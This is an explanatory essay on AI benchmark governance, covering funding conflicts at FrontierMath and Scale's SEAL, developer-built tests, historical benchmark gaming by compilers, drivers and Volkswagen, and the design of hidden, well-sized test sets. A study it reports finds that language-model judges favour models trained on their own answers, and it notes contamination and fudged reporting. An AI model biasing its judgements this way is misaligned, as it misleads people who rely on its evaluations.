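Epoch AI, a research non-profit, paid mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it used the model's FrontierMath score as evidence of a breakthrough. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement. OpenAI had also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

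After the criticism, Epoch explained that OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to most of them, but that Epoch was withholding the solutions to a smaller held-out set. Epoch also conceded that it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known who was paying.

Branford and Kraft go too far in calling the episode a scandal and saying that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". They present no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and they accept that widespread deliberate misconduct would be hard or impossible to prove. Their complaint about secrecy is fair, however, because readers of the o3 announcement who didn't know of OpenAI's involvement would reasonably have taken FrontierMath for an independent test.

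OpenAI could also have gained from access without breaking its promise not to train on the benchmark. A developer that can see the problems and solutions can choose which version of a model to announce, adjust the harness, or leave the benchmark out of its announcement if the scores are poor. Epoch's held-out problems are a better safeguard than the promise because they make it possible to compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI has seen and problems it has not.

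A small held-out set can only expose large differences. If a model solves about a quarter of 50 held-out problems, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect modest score inflation.

When Epoch added a harder tier in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding and withheld some of the problems from OpenAI. Those terms are better, although OpenAI still had an advantage over other developers on the remaining problems. A keeper in the same position would do better still to own the problems itself and get the promise in writing. It should also tell the people writing the problems who the funder is before announcing it publicly, and announce it before anyone reports a score.

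### Data firms that rank their customers

Companies that supply training data are well qualified to write tests because they employ experts, know how to check their work and can keep the results private. Scale AI, one of the largest, runs the SEAL rankings, which use hidden prompts and its own expert judges. But Scale also sells training data to the companies it ranks, and its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere.

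Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that a firm that evaluates models and also supplies training data to their developers could favour its paying clients in two ways. It could do so deliberately, by testing the things their models do well. It could also do so by accident, because the people who write a client's training examples come to prefer certain kinds of answer. If the same people then judge the models, they may prefer the model that learned from them, even when the prompts are hidden.

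To estimate the accidental effect, Bansal and Maini simulated two data firms, Alpha and Beta. GPT-4o stood in for Alpha's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Beta's. The two models had almost equal ratings at the time on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers. Each model answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a small Mistral model on Alpha's answers and another on Beta's, then had both GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies on 805 new queries.

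| Judge | Preferred the model trained on Alpha's answers | Preferred the model trained on Beta's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Alpha's judge rated the two models almost equally, while Beta's rated Beta's model clearly higher. Bansal and Maini converted these votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a larger gap means a more lopsided expected result. Alpha's model led by 7 points under Alpha's judge and trailed by 81 under Beta's. Developers have publicly boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points, so changing the judge could easily reverse a ranking that people care about.

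The paper also gives each judge a separate "self-bias" figure, 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.5 per cent for Claude. The figures differ only because the paper divides the same gap of 93 votes (407 minus 314, and 489 minus 396) by different totals, although it suggests that the difference may reflect how the judges evaluate. The experiment can measure how far the two judges disagree, but not how much each is biased. If Beta's model really was better, the biased judge may have been Alpha.

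The simulation also does not show how large the effect is at a real company. A single language model wrote all of a firm's training answers and cast all of its votes, whereas a real firm employs many people with different tastes. Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in SEAL's current rankings. Maini also worked for DatologyAI, a data company. The mechanism is still plausible, and a firm could avoid much of the effect by having one group of people write training data and another judge models.

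Bansal and Maini recommend that firms publish a statement of their financial interests, and point to the internal barriers that financial companies use to separate departments with conflicting interests. A barrier would help keep test prompts from sales staff, but it would do less to counter the wish to keep a large customer happy, because senior managers on both sides share it.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Scale runs SEAL, and until then had sold to the companies it ranked there, including Meta. The purchase does not prove that anyone altered a ranking, but outsiders cannot easily check, because Scale controls the questions and the marking. Wohnig and colleagues describe SEAL's quality control as opaque and internal to the vendor, and warn that private benchmarks in general shift authority to whoever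 curates them.

Their own remedy is to have no single curator. In PeerBench, their prototype platform, many contributors would write tests and review one another's work. They would publish a digital fingerprint of each test beforehand so that nobody could quietly change it, and the platform would replace some of the questions in every round. Developers' employees could presumably join too, and PeerBench relies on a reputation system to discourage them from colluding. Whether that would deter a well-funded company is an open question.

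### Developers that write their own benchmarks

In the least separated arrangement, which is very common, a company designs a benchmark and tests its own models on it. Google DeepMind wrote FACTS Grounding, and Google's subsidiary Kaggle hosts the leaderboard, which ranks Google's models against others. OpenAI wrote GDPval, a test based on work that professionals do, and reports its own models' scores on it.

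There is a reasonable case for letting developers build benchmarks. They are often the first to notice that an old test has become too easy or that a new kind of failure matters. They can pay specialists without waiting for a grant, and they can have a test ready in weeks when a committee might take a year. Telling them to stop would leave the public with fewer and older benchmarks. Independence from developers doesn't guarantee quality either. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from all kinds of sources, in which more than half of the benchmarks had a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition at all.

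Developers sometimes report results that go against their interests. OpenAI's first published GDPval results put a model from its rival Anthropic at the top. As with the DNA program Bowtie, a good score that a developer reports for a rival is easier to believe than one it reports for itself.

The objection is that the designer makes dozens of small decisions that can change a ranking, and few of them look like cheating. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, written by the non-profit Center for AI Safety with Scale. They say the organisers picked five models and kept only questions that all five got wrong. The organisers wanted hard questions, but this method also handicaps those five models against any newcomer.

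Suppose two models can each solve half of all possible questions, but not the same half. If the designer keeps only the questions the first model fails, the first scores zero, and the second gets full marks if it can solve exactly the questions the first cannot. The gap comes entirely from how the designer filtered the questions. A developer that filtered with its own model would probably hurt its own ranking, while one that used a competitor's model could give itself a false lead, perhaps without noticing.

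A developer may still control how a test is run and reported when someone else writes it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the benchmark results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission, though it is one former employee's account. If he is right, using only outside benchmarks would not have solved the problem, because Meta still decided which model to use for each benchmark and what to publish.

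How much this separation matters depends on who uses the score. Branford and Kraft distinguish evaluations that help engineers improve a system from those that help customers choose one or regulators approve one. A laboratory's own benchmark can serve the first purpose well, since a misleading score mostly wastes the engineers' own time. Customers and regulators need someone outside the laboratory to run the test and report every result, even if the laboratory wrote the questions.

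| Keeper | Who designs | Who pays | What stays hidden | What came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body (NIST's speech tests and TREC) | Agency staff and track organisers, with advice from researchers | Government | Test data until shortly before the deadline; in TREC, relevance judgements until after it | Good test results that did not carry over to real use; a dispute over automatic judges | Harder and less familiar tasks; automatic judges now face a test of their own |
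| Consortium (MLCommons) | Members, including vendors | Members | Little in MLPerf; the official prompts in AILuminate | Vendors can skip tasks that do not suit them; rivals cannot inspect hidden prompts | MLCommons added hidden prompts when it moved into safety testing |
| Non-profit (Epoch AI's FrontierMath) | Epoch and the mathematicians it hired | OpenAI | Most problems from the public; some solutions from OpenAI | Undisclosed funding and a verbal promise not to train | Disclosure of funding; held-out problems |
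| Data firm (Scale's SEAL) | The firm and its experts | The firm, which also sells training data to developers | Prompts | Ranked companies were customers, and one became part-owner | Critics proposed financial disclosure and separate staff |
| Developer (FACTS Grounding, GDPval) | The developer | The developer | Varies; half the items in FACTS Grounding | The developer can influence the questions, the running of the test and the published results | Some developers publish only part of a test, or report rivals' wins |

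## What benchmark keepers in other fields prevented and missed

Most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, so their keepers have had little time to learn from mistakes. People have tested computers, cars and predictions of protein structure for decades, and manufacturers have gamed many of the tests. Outsiders, competitors or the keepers usually exposed the gaming by measuring something slightly different from what the official test measured.

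### SPEC and the compiler writers

SPEC, the consortium of computer vendors, began with a set of ten test programs in 1989. Each vendor chose its own compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. A compiler may rearrange a program as long as the answers stay the same, so a vendor could raise its score without changing the hardware. Customers often benefit too, because a better compiler speeds up their own programs.

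One of the ten programs, matrix300, multiplied large tables of numbers. SPEC had included it to exercise the computer's memory, but compiler writers found a way to do this in small blocks, so the chip rarely had to fetch anything from main memory. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* compares a standard compiler with an enhanced version, which made matrix300 run more than nine times as fast but made essentially no difference to eight of the other nine programs. SPEC's use of a geometric mean reduced the effect on the overall score but did not remove it.

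The trick was fairly easy to spot because SPEC's licence required vendors to disclose all ten results along with the overall score, though Slater (1992) complained in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that many vendors ignored this rule. The newsletter had reported the problem in December 1991, and early in 1992 SPEC released a new set without matrix300. The score of IBM's fastest system on scientific calculations fell from 160.9 to 93.6, which Slater attributed mainly to the removal of that program. IBM kept a figure from the old set in its press releases. Sun quoted only the new figures, but it had gained less from matrix300 than its competitors had.

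Another program, eqntott, lasted six years. *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* (Weicker, 1995) explains that it spent about 80 per cent of its time in one small routine that compared lists of numbers. SPEC knew this when it kept eqntott for the 1992 set. Compiler writers then found several shortcuts that made the routine trivial, which nobody had expected. One was to fetch two or four numbers from memory at once instead of one at a time, which is legitimate but helps eqntott much more than it helps most programs.

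Weicker, who represented the computer maker Siemens Nixdorf at SPEC, suggests checking whether a suspicious optimisation produces correct results for every other program, and whether it also speeds up programs that are similar but not identical to the benchmark. For the second check, a tester writes a near-copy of the benchmark and examines what the compiler does with it. Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone had published some near-copies of eqntott, though Weicker thought the technique was "still more of an art". SPEC's members disagreed about whether they should rule on individual optimisations, but they agreed to avoid programs that spend most of their time in one small part of their code, and to change the programs from time to time.

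They still used the 2017 set for nine years. In February 2024, SPEC added a notice to more than 2,600 results that vendors had obtained with a version of Intel's compiler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. According to the notice, reprinted in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), the compiler used advance knowledge of SPEC's code and data to speed up one program. SPEC would publish no more results that relied on this optimisation, but it left the old ones in its database "for historical reference".

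In *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, ServeTheHome compared an affected server with one that used a newer, slightly faster Intel chip and a later compiler. The newer server scored higher on nine of the ten programs but markedly lower on the tenth, the one in SPEC's notice. ServeTheHome estimated that the optimisation had raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. Intel had already removed the optimisation when the notices appeared, and the site suspected that SPEC had known about the optimisation for some time. Until then, buyers had presumably been comparing servers on the inflated scores.

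SPEC (2026) released a new set of 52 programs in May 2026. Its rules ban "benchmark specials", meaning methods tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that they would not reasonably help independently written software. SPEC provides two objective tests:

- A method is a special if, for example, it recognises a SPEC program by name, or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark.
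- It is not a special if it speeds up at least one piece of independently written, real-world code by more than 1.75 per cent, comparing the median of ten runs with the method switched on and ten with it off.

If a method meets both descriptions or neither, SPEC's committee has to use its judgement. The second test seems lenient, because a vendor with thousands of programs to search could probably find one that a narrow trick speeds up by 2 per cent.

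The committee's members come from AMD, Intel, Nvidia and other competing companies. Silber-Chaussumier (2026), in *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, describes this as a strength, though she chairs the committee and so is hardly neutral. SPEC employs no independent auditors. Its rules rely on testers being honest, and vendors may publish without peer review. The main protection is that vendors must describe how they got a result and use components that ordinary customers can obtain, so a sceptical competitor can repeat the test.

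### The TPC's auditors

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), another consortium of vendors, decided it did need auditors. It tests database systems on work such as recording bank withdrawals. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) is an insider's account, but a frank one.

In the mid-1980s, vendors advertised their results on a loosely defined test called TP1, which came from IBM. In 1985 the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a stricter test, DebitCredit. It required vendors to state the full cost of the system, including five years of maintenance, and to complete 95 per cent of transactions in under a second. Many vendors ignored the requirements that hurt their results and still advertised their DebitCredit scores. Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, thought a better test was useless with nobody in charge of it, and in August 1988 he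 persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). It published its first benchmark, TPC-A, in 1989.

The TPC then added enforcement in stages, usually after something had gone wrong. Rivals challenged results as soon as vendors published them, so the TPC set up a board to hear complaints and gave its members the power to strike out a result. Vendors with valid results then began to exaggerate them in advertisements, so in June 1991 the TPC adopted rules on publicity.

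In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software solely to inflate its TPC-A results, and said ordinary customers would not use it. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley concedes that it had a point, because the rules did not mention such "benchmark specials". The TPC never decided whether Oracle's option was one, but in September it banned specials, effective June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and had withdrawn all its results by October 1994.

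The TPC also began certifying auditors, who had to approve every result before a vendor could publish it. Until then, it could only remove a bad result after publication, when the result had already embarrassed the TPC and cost competitors sales. Shanley calls the auditors "very effective" but does not report how many results they stopped.

Auditors could not prevent scores from rising faster than real performance. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions a second to 3,692, a 111-fold increase. Shanley accepts that part of this was real progress, but the first results came from poorly tuned systems, and vendors had learned from one another how to run the test well, all without breaking the rules. Buyers could still use TPC-A to compare systems tested at about the same time, but the scores were a poor guide to how much databases had improved.

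Under TPC's *Policies v6.20*, would-be auditors normally take an exam with a pass mark of 85 per cent, serve an apprenticeship and face an interview. They work as independent contractors for the vendors, which creates its own problems. TPC's *Submission Checklist* requires an independent auditor for the larger benchmarks but allows a board of TPC members to check the smaller ones instead. Complaints about published results go to a seven-member board, whose members may vote even on cases that involve their own company.

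The fines are small, normally $500 to $2,000 for a major violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the company has had another major publicity violation in the previous four years. In *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009), the TPC announced that it had fined Oracle over advertisements in the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that claimed Oracle and Sun were faster than IBM, with no official published result to support the claim. eWEEK's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* puts the fine at $10,000, which was probably less than the advertisements cost. But the TPC had never publicised such a case before, and a public reprimand that competitors can show to customers may well hurt more than the fine.

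### Graphics cards and phones

The software company Futuremark sold 3DMark, a test of how quickly a computer can draw scenes like those in a video game. Manufacturers of graphics cards supply drivers, the software through which other programs control the card. In 2003, companies that paid for early access to Futuremark's tests through its beta programme noticed that Nvidia's driver was drawing parts of 3DMark03 strangely. The camera followed a fixed path in the ordinary test, but their edition let them move it freely. When they moved it off that path, the sky stopped abruptly just outside the normal view. The driver had detected the test and was not drawing parts of the scene that the fixed camera would never show.

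Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) describes eight such detection mechanisms. Futuremark's engineers could usually defeat them with a trivial change to the test's code that left the work and the picture the same. On the altered version, one Nvidia card's score fell from 5,806 to 4,679, a drop of 19.4 per cent. Futuremark gives the drop as 24.1 per cent, which is how far the driver had inflated the lower score. A card from Nvidia's rival ATI lost 1.9 per cent. The Register's *ATI admits it ‘optimised’ drivers for 3DMark 03* reports that ATI admitted tuning its driver for the test and promised to remove the changes.

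Futuremark published its findings on 23 May, along with a patch that stopped the drivers from recognising the test. Eleven days later, it and Nvidia issued a joint statement, quoted in The Register's *FutureMark* (2003), that called the driver's design "an application specific optimisation and not a cheat". They argued that graphics chips differ in how precisely they calculate, and game developers write separate code for different chips, so a driver may reasonably substitute code that suits its own chip. That could excuse the mechanisms that drew a similar picture more efficiently, but not the missing sky, because a driver can only leave that out if the camera's path is known in advance, and in a game the player usually controls the camera.

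Manufacturers helped fund 3DMark through beta-programme fees, and Nvidia had left the programme earlier that year. The Register thought Futuremark could not risk antagonising Nvidia. Futuremark's motives are hard to establish from outside, and both companies had lawyers involved, but a benchmark keeper with other income would have found it easier to stand by its audit. That September, Futuremark (2003) published guidelines on which driver optimisations it would accept.

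Futuremark was firmer with phone makers ten years later. Reviewers had found phones that detected benchmark apps and ran their processors harder while one was open. AnandTech's *Futuremark Begins Delisting "Cheating" Mobile Devices from 3DMark Database* reported in November 2013 that Futuremark had removed the scores of several Samsung and HTC devices and moved those devices to the bottom of its rankings. Owners could still run the test, but anyone comparing phones could see the penalty. Samsung later updated its software, and Futuremark restored scores only for the versions that complied. The Galaxy S4, for example, had valid scores on Android 4.2.2 and 4.4 but not on 4.3. Tying the penalty to the software version gave Samsung a reason to fix the problem.

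### Car emissions and crash tests

Governments set the tests for car emissions, but for years a car's official figures came from a short laboratory drive on rollers, using a sequence of speeds that manufacturers knew in advance. European manufacturers could also legally prepare a car in ways unlike normal use, such as fully charging its battery.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, compared the official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets in its *From Laboratory to Road* reports. Real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9 per cent for cars sold in 2001 and by about 40 per cent for cars sold in the mid-2010s. People who keep fuel records may not be typical drivers, but that would not explain why the gap grew so much. Manufacturers were reducing emissions faster in the laboratory than on the road.

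The Volkswagen case concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, and a deliberate fraud. In 2013 the ICCT commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens, and one of them emitted up to 35 times the legal limit on some routes. Both Volkswagens passed the official laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so diesel technology in general did not explain the excess.

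The researchers published their results in May 2014 but had no power to make Volkswagen respond, as California's regulator did. After Volkswagen offered a software update, the regulator retested the cars and found that they still polluted too much. It and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then declined to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen properly explained the excess pollution. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. It had sold such cars in America since the 2009 model year, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

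European officials had begun work on a road test before the scandal, and from September 2017 new models had to pass one. Testers fit portable equipment to the car and drive it in ordinary traffic, so the software has no fixed sequence of speeds to recognise. But road conditions vary, and the rules at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly to cover the uncertainty of measuring on the road and partly to give manufacturers time to adapt.

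American crash tests are a milder example. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, introduced a "small overlap" test, in which the outer quarter of a car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Many models did badly at first, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the IIHS ran the test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had its top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn the same rating.

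Protecting the driver first was not cheating, and it made some sense because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. But buyers had reason to assume that a top rating covered both front seats. The IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017, about five years after the original test.

### Predicting protein structures blind

A protein is a long chain of chemical units that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have tested methods of predicting protein shapes in a contest held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

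The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have worked out but not published, or expect to work out soon. They give the contestants only the sequence of units in each chain. Contestants send in their predicted shapes before the real ones become public, and independent assessors compare the two without knowing which team made which prediction. A common score is the average of four percentages:

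(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of units whose predicted position is within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A perfect prediction scores 100.

Contestants can learn from past rounds, but they cannot tune their methods to unpublished answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, reached a median score of about 92, far ahead of the other entrants. Most other scientists accepted the score quickly because it came from CASP. If DeepMind had reported it from its own test, they would have had good reason to suspect overfitting.

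CASP depends on laboratories continuing to supply unpublished structures and on funding for its organisers. In 2025 its grant from the National Institutes of Health ran out, which put the contest's future in doubt even though its results were as credible as before.

### What exposed the gaming, and who could act on it

| Test | What competitors did | Who exposed it | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
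| SPEC's eqntott | Found shortcuts for one small routine | Compiler specialists, using near-copies | Six years until SPEC dropped it | New programs, clearer rules |
| SPEC CPU 2017 | Tuned a compiler to one program | Not stated in SPEC's notice | About two years | Notices on results; detailed tests for specials in 2026 |
| TPC-A | Allegedly added an option for the test alone | A consulting firm | 18 months from accusation to withdrawal | Ban on specials; certified auditors |
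| 3DMark03 | Detected the test and skipped work | Beta members and reviewers | Months | Patch, then guidelines for drivers |
| American diesel test | Detected the test and cut emissions only then | University researchers working for a non-profit | About seven years | Closer checks by regulators |
| IIHS small overlap | Strengthened the tested side first | The IIHS itself | Four years | Passenger-side rating |

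The table can only include gaming that somebody discovered, so it cannot show how much these keepers prevented or how much went unnoticed. It may also make small variations on a test look more effective than they are, because it omits any trick they failed to expose. Even so, the variations took little effort compared with the harm they uncovered. Swapping two registers (a chip's small storage slots) in the test's code, moving a camera or driving a car out of the laboratory was enough to distinguish a real improvement from one that existed only in the test. A keeper could make such changes routinely and without warning, instead of waiting for an outsider to become suspicious.

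Outsiders could do this work because they could obtain the product. A magazine can buy a graphics card, and a university can rent a car. Someone testing an AI model on its developer's servers is in a weaker position, because the developer can change the model between the official test and a repeat test.

Those who found a problem could not always fix it themselves. The Standish Group needed the TPC to change its rules, and the West Virginia researchers needed a regulator that could keep cars off the market. SPEC could act alone, but it left the Intel results in its database, so buyers had to read the notes to learn that a score was inflated.

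A benchmark keeper's independence from the companies it tests also depends on how it is funded. Futuremark relied partly on fees from the firms it was policing, and softened its verdict on one of them within two weeks. CASP avoided that conflict by using public money, but had no secure replacement when the grant ended. The IIHS probably has the best arrangement of the three. The insurers who fund it pay out less when cars protect the people inside them, so they benefit from an accurate test whichever manufacturer comes first.

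## Building a test set that stays unseen

Most keepers of AI benchmarks have no steady supply of unpublished answers, as the protein contest CASP does. They could collect questions from the web, but models may already have trained on them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. A keeper who wants an unseen test usually has to make one, in roughly this order:

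1. Write new items, or pay experts to write them.
2. Restrict who sees them. Keep a list of everyone with access, encrypt the files, and put a unique string of characters in each one so that developers can filter it out of their training data if it leaks.
3. Check that every item has a correct and defensible answer and is not a near-copy of another.
4. Split the items into public and private parts of equal difficulty.
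5. Set a date for replacing them before the first results come in, because later there will always be a reason to wait.
6. Publish the old items when they go out of use, so that outsiders can check past scores.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) follows several of these steps to test how well models know 30 languages. Professional linguists write sentences that depend on grammatical features that English lacks. They check one another's work and keep the sentences that are hardest for current models. The team keeps the scored sentences private and publishes separate examples. As with Humanity's Last Exam, keeping only the hard items probably puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage.

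The last step, retiring the benchmark, is easy to neglect. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria for design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They describe retirement as a fifth stage, in which the keeper announces a plan, archives the material and marks the benchmark as retired. But they had no criteria for this stage because they could not assess the retirement of benchmarks still in use.

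### What to hide and what to publish

Truong and colleagues recommend that a test's keeper hide its *content* (the questions, answer keys and scoring rules) and publish its *design* (the ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so). They compare how five tests handle each.

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, an American university entrance exam | Live questions hidden | Specifications and validation studies published |
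| NIST's face recognition test | Hidden, often even afterwards | Protocols published, with limited detail about the tasks |
| Scale's SEAL | Hidden | Broad categories published, details hidden |
| Chatbot Arena | Users keep writing new prompts; the scoring rule is public | Ranking method and logs published |
| HELM, a Stanford benchmark | Almost all published, except some medical items | Fully documented |

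The College Board, which owns the SAT, publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades. Admissions officers can therefore judge whether the exam is useful without seeing the questions in advance.

Truong and colleagues base their argument for secrecy partly on economics. In one model they cite, an employer rewards a worker for two tasks without revealing which counts for more, so a cautious worker puts effort into both. This can work better than any open scheme if the worker also knows more than the employer about which task is easier. A developer with a large budget may be less cautious than that worker. Truong and colleagues also accept that openness works better in some models.

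Their definition groups scoring rules with the content they would hide, but they later list scoring criteria among the things to publish. Publishing the rules is usually better, because nobody can interpret a score without knowing how the keeper calculated it. Publication also rarely helps a model to answer, since knowing that each correct answer earns one point does not reveal any answers. The exception is a scoring method that developers can exploit directly, such as an automatic judge that gives long answers higher scores.

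*BetterBench* favours more openness. It gives credit for providing access to the test data or the method of generating them, because outsiders otherwise cannot reproduce a result. Anka Reuel co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible if the keeper of the test data delays access instead of refusing it.

### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each and a larger training set.

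| Set | Who sees the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Development and practice |
| Semi-private | The foundation, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Ranking commercial models; standings during the yearly contest |
| Private | A few trusted people | Final ranking in the contest |

ARC Prize has a semi-private set because testing a commercial model requires sending it the tasks. The foundation requires the companies to agree not to keep the tasks, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. The private set is safer because contestants' programs run without internet access. That rule also excludes commercial models that run only on their developers' servers, so some of the best-known systems are never tested on the private set.

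In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize also required teams to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, so they could not decide whether to disclose their methods based on the results.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version, describes how the foundation made the tasks. Staff and partners supplied more than they needed, and 407 people tried them in supervised sessions. The foundation kept a task only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. Reviewers then removed overlap between pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve. Two more people worked through every task in the three evaluation sets.

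Participants received $115 to $150 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task they solved. With 515 sessions, the foundation must have spent about $60,000 to $77,000 on attendance fees alone. This gives others who maintain test sets some idea of what it costs to check that people can solve their items.

The foundation now releases a new version of the test roughly once a year, but the first version had no replacement schedule. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks. The foundation estimates that these contests disclosed about 10,000 scores, each of which may have revealed a little about the tasks.

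### How many items

A score on a limited number of items is an estimate of how a model would do on an endless supply of similar ones. If the model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the *standard error*, which is the typical size of the random error in that estimate, is:

√(p(1−p)/n)

For a model that gets half the items right, this gives:

| Items | Standard error | 95 per cent margin |
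|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 |
| 120 | 4.6 points | ±8.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 |

Halving the sampling error in a score takes four times as many items, so the keeper of a test set should decide how large a difference matters before commissioning items. Fifty items can separate a model that solves 20 per cent from one that solves 70 per cent, but they are almost useless for separating 50 per cent from 55.

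The formula assumes that items are independent. If a 500-item set consists of 100 groups of five near-copies, and a model gets each group either all right or all wrong, the set is only as informative as 100 items, with a standard error of 5 points. This is a practical reason to remove overlapping tasks, as ARC Prize did.

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than the table suggests, because both face the same easy and hard questions. Only the items on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 500 items, model A solves 40 that B misses, and B solves 20 that A misses. A leads by 4 points, and the standard error of that lead is:

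√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.5 points

If each model had been tested on a different set of 500, the standard error would have been about 3.2 points, and a 4-point lead could easily have been luck. Benchmark maintainers should publish these figures with their rankings, but Reuel and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they assessed did not report statistical significance.

### Matching the public and private parts

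The public and private items must be equally hard for a gap between a model's scores on them to be evidence that it trained on the public ones. If the private items are harder, a model that never trained on the public items will still appear to have overfitted, while if the public items are harder, a model that has memorised some of them may get the same score on both sets.

In ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks were easier than the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation measured how many people solved each task and sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by only one percentage point between sets. In ARC-AGI-3, where models have to work out how to play small interactive games, the public set is harder than the semi-private one.

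When the foundation checks an outside team's entry, it expects the public and semi-private scores to agree within 10 percentage points on the first version, 3 on the second and 15 on the third. The 3-point limit looks too strict for sets of only 120 tasks. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is:

√(p(1−p)/120 + p(1−p)/120)

At a score of 50 per cent this is about 6.5 points, so an honest entry would break the limit more often than not, unless matching the sets removes most of the random variation. At 5 per cent, a good score when ARC-AGI-2 came out, it is 2.8 points and the limit makes more sense.

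The foundation also watches for a shrinking gap between the two scores, which could mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap will also shrink when models can solve nearly everything in both sets.

Matching the sets by human difficulty does not guarantee that they will be equally hard for a machine. The foundation mostly put newly written tasks in the hidden sets and left previously published ones public, so the sets may differ in ways that the human results do not reveal. A keeper building a new test could write all the items first, group them by difficulty, and divide each group between the sets at random, which tends to balance even features that nobody measured.

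### Fixed and renewed sets

A fixed hidden set allows comparisons over several years, but its keeper can never be certain that it is still hidden. Benchmarks such as LiveBench and ArxivRoll replace their items instead of trying to keep the same ones hidden indefinitely.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, which is designed to produce a new test every six months from newly posted research papers. A program turns passages from these papers into questions that ask a model to put shuffled sentences back in order, choose the sentences that fill gaps, or pick the real continuation from several options. After one round of testing, the team publishes the questions and marks them as expired.

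The random choices in this process seem to have little effect on scores. When Liang and colleagues generated one test 32 times from the same papers, the standard deviation of a small Llama model's score was less than one point. ArxivRoll's rankings agreed fairly well with those of Chatbot Arena, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 depending on the type of question.

Liang and colleagues criticise LiveBench for covering only narrow fields. ArxivRoll covers more fields, but it has only three kinds of question. All three test how passages fit together, so a model could be good at ordering sentences from a chemistry paper and still be poor at chemistry.

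New papers are also new only to models that finished training before the papers appeared. If a keeper builds a test from papers posted in March, a model released in August may already have trained on them. The keeper needs to know when each model's training data end, and usually has to trust the date the developer gives.

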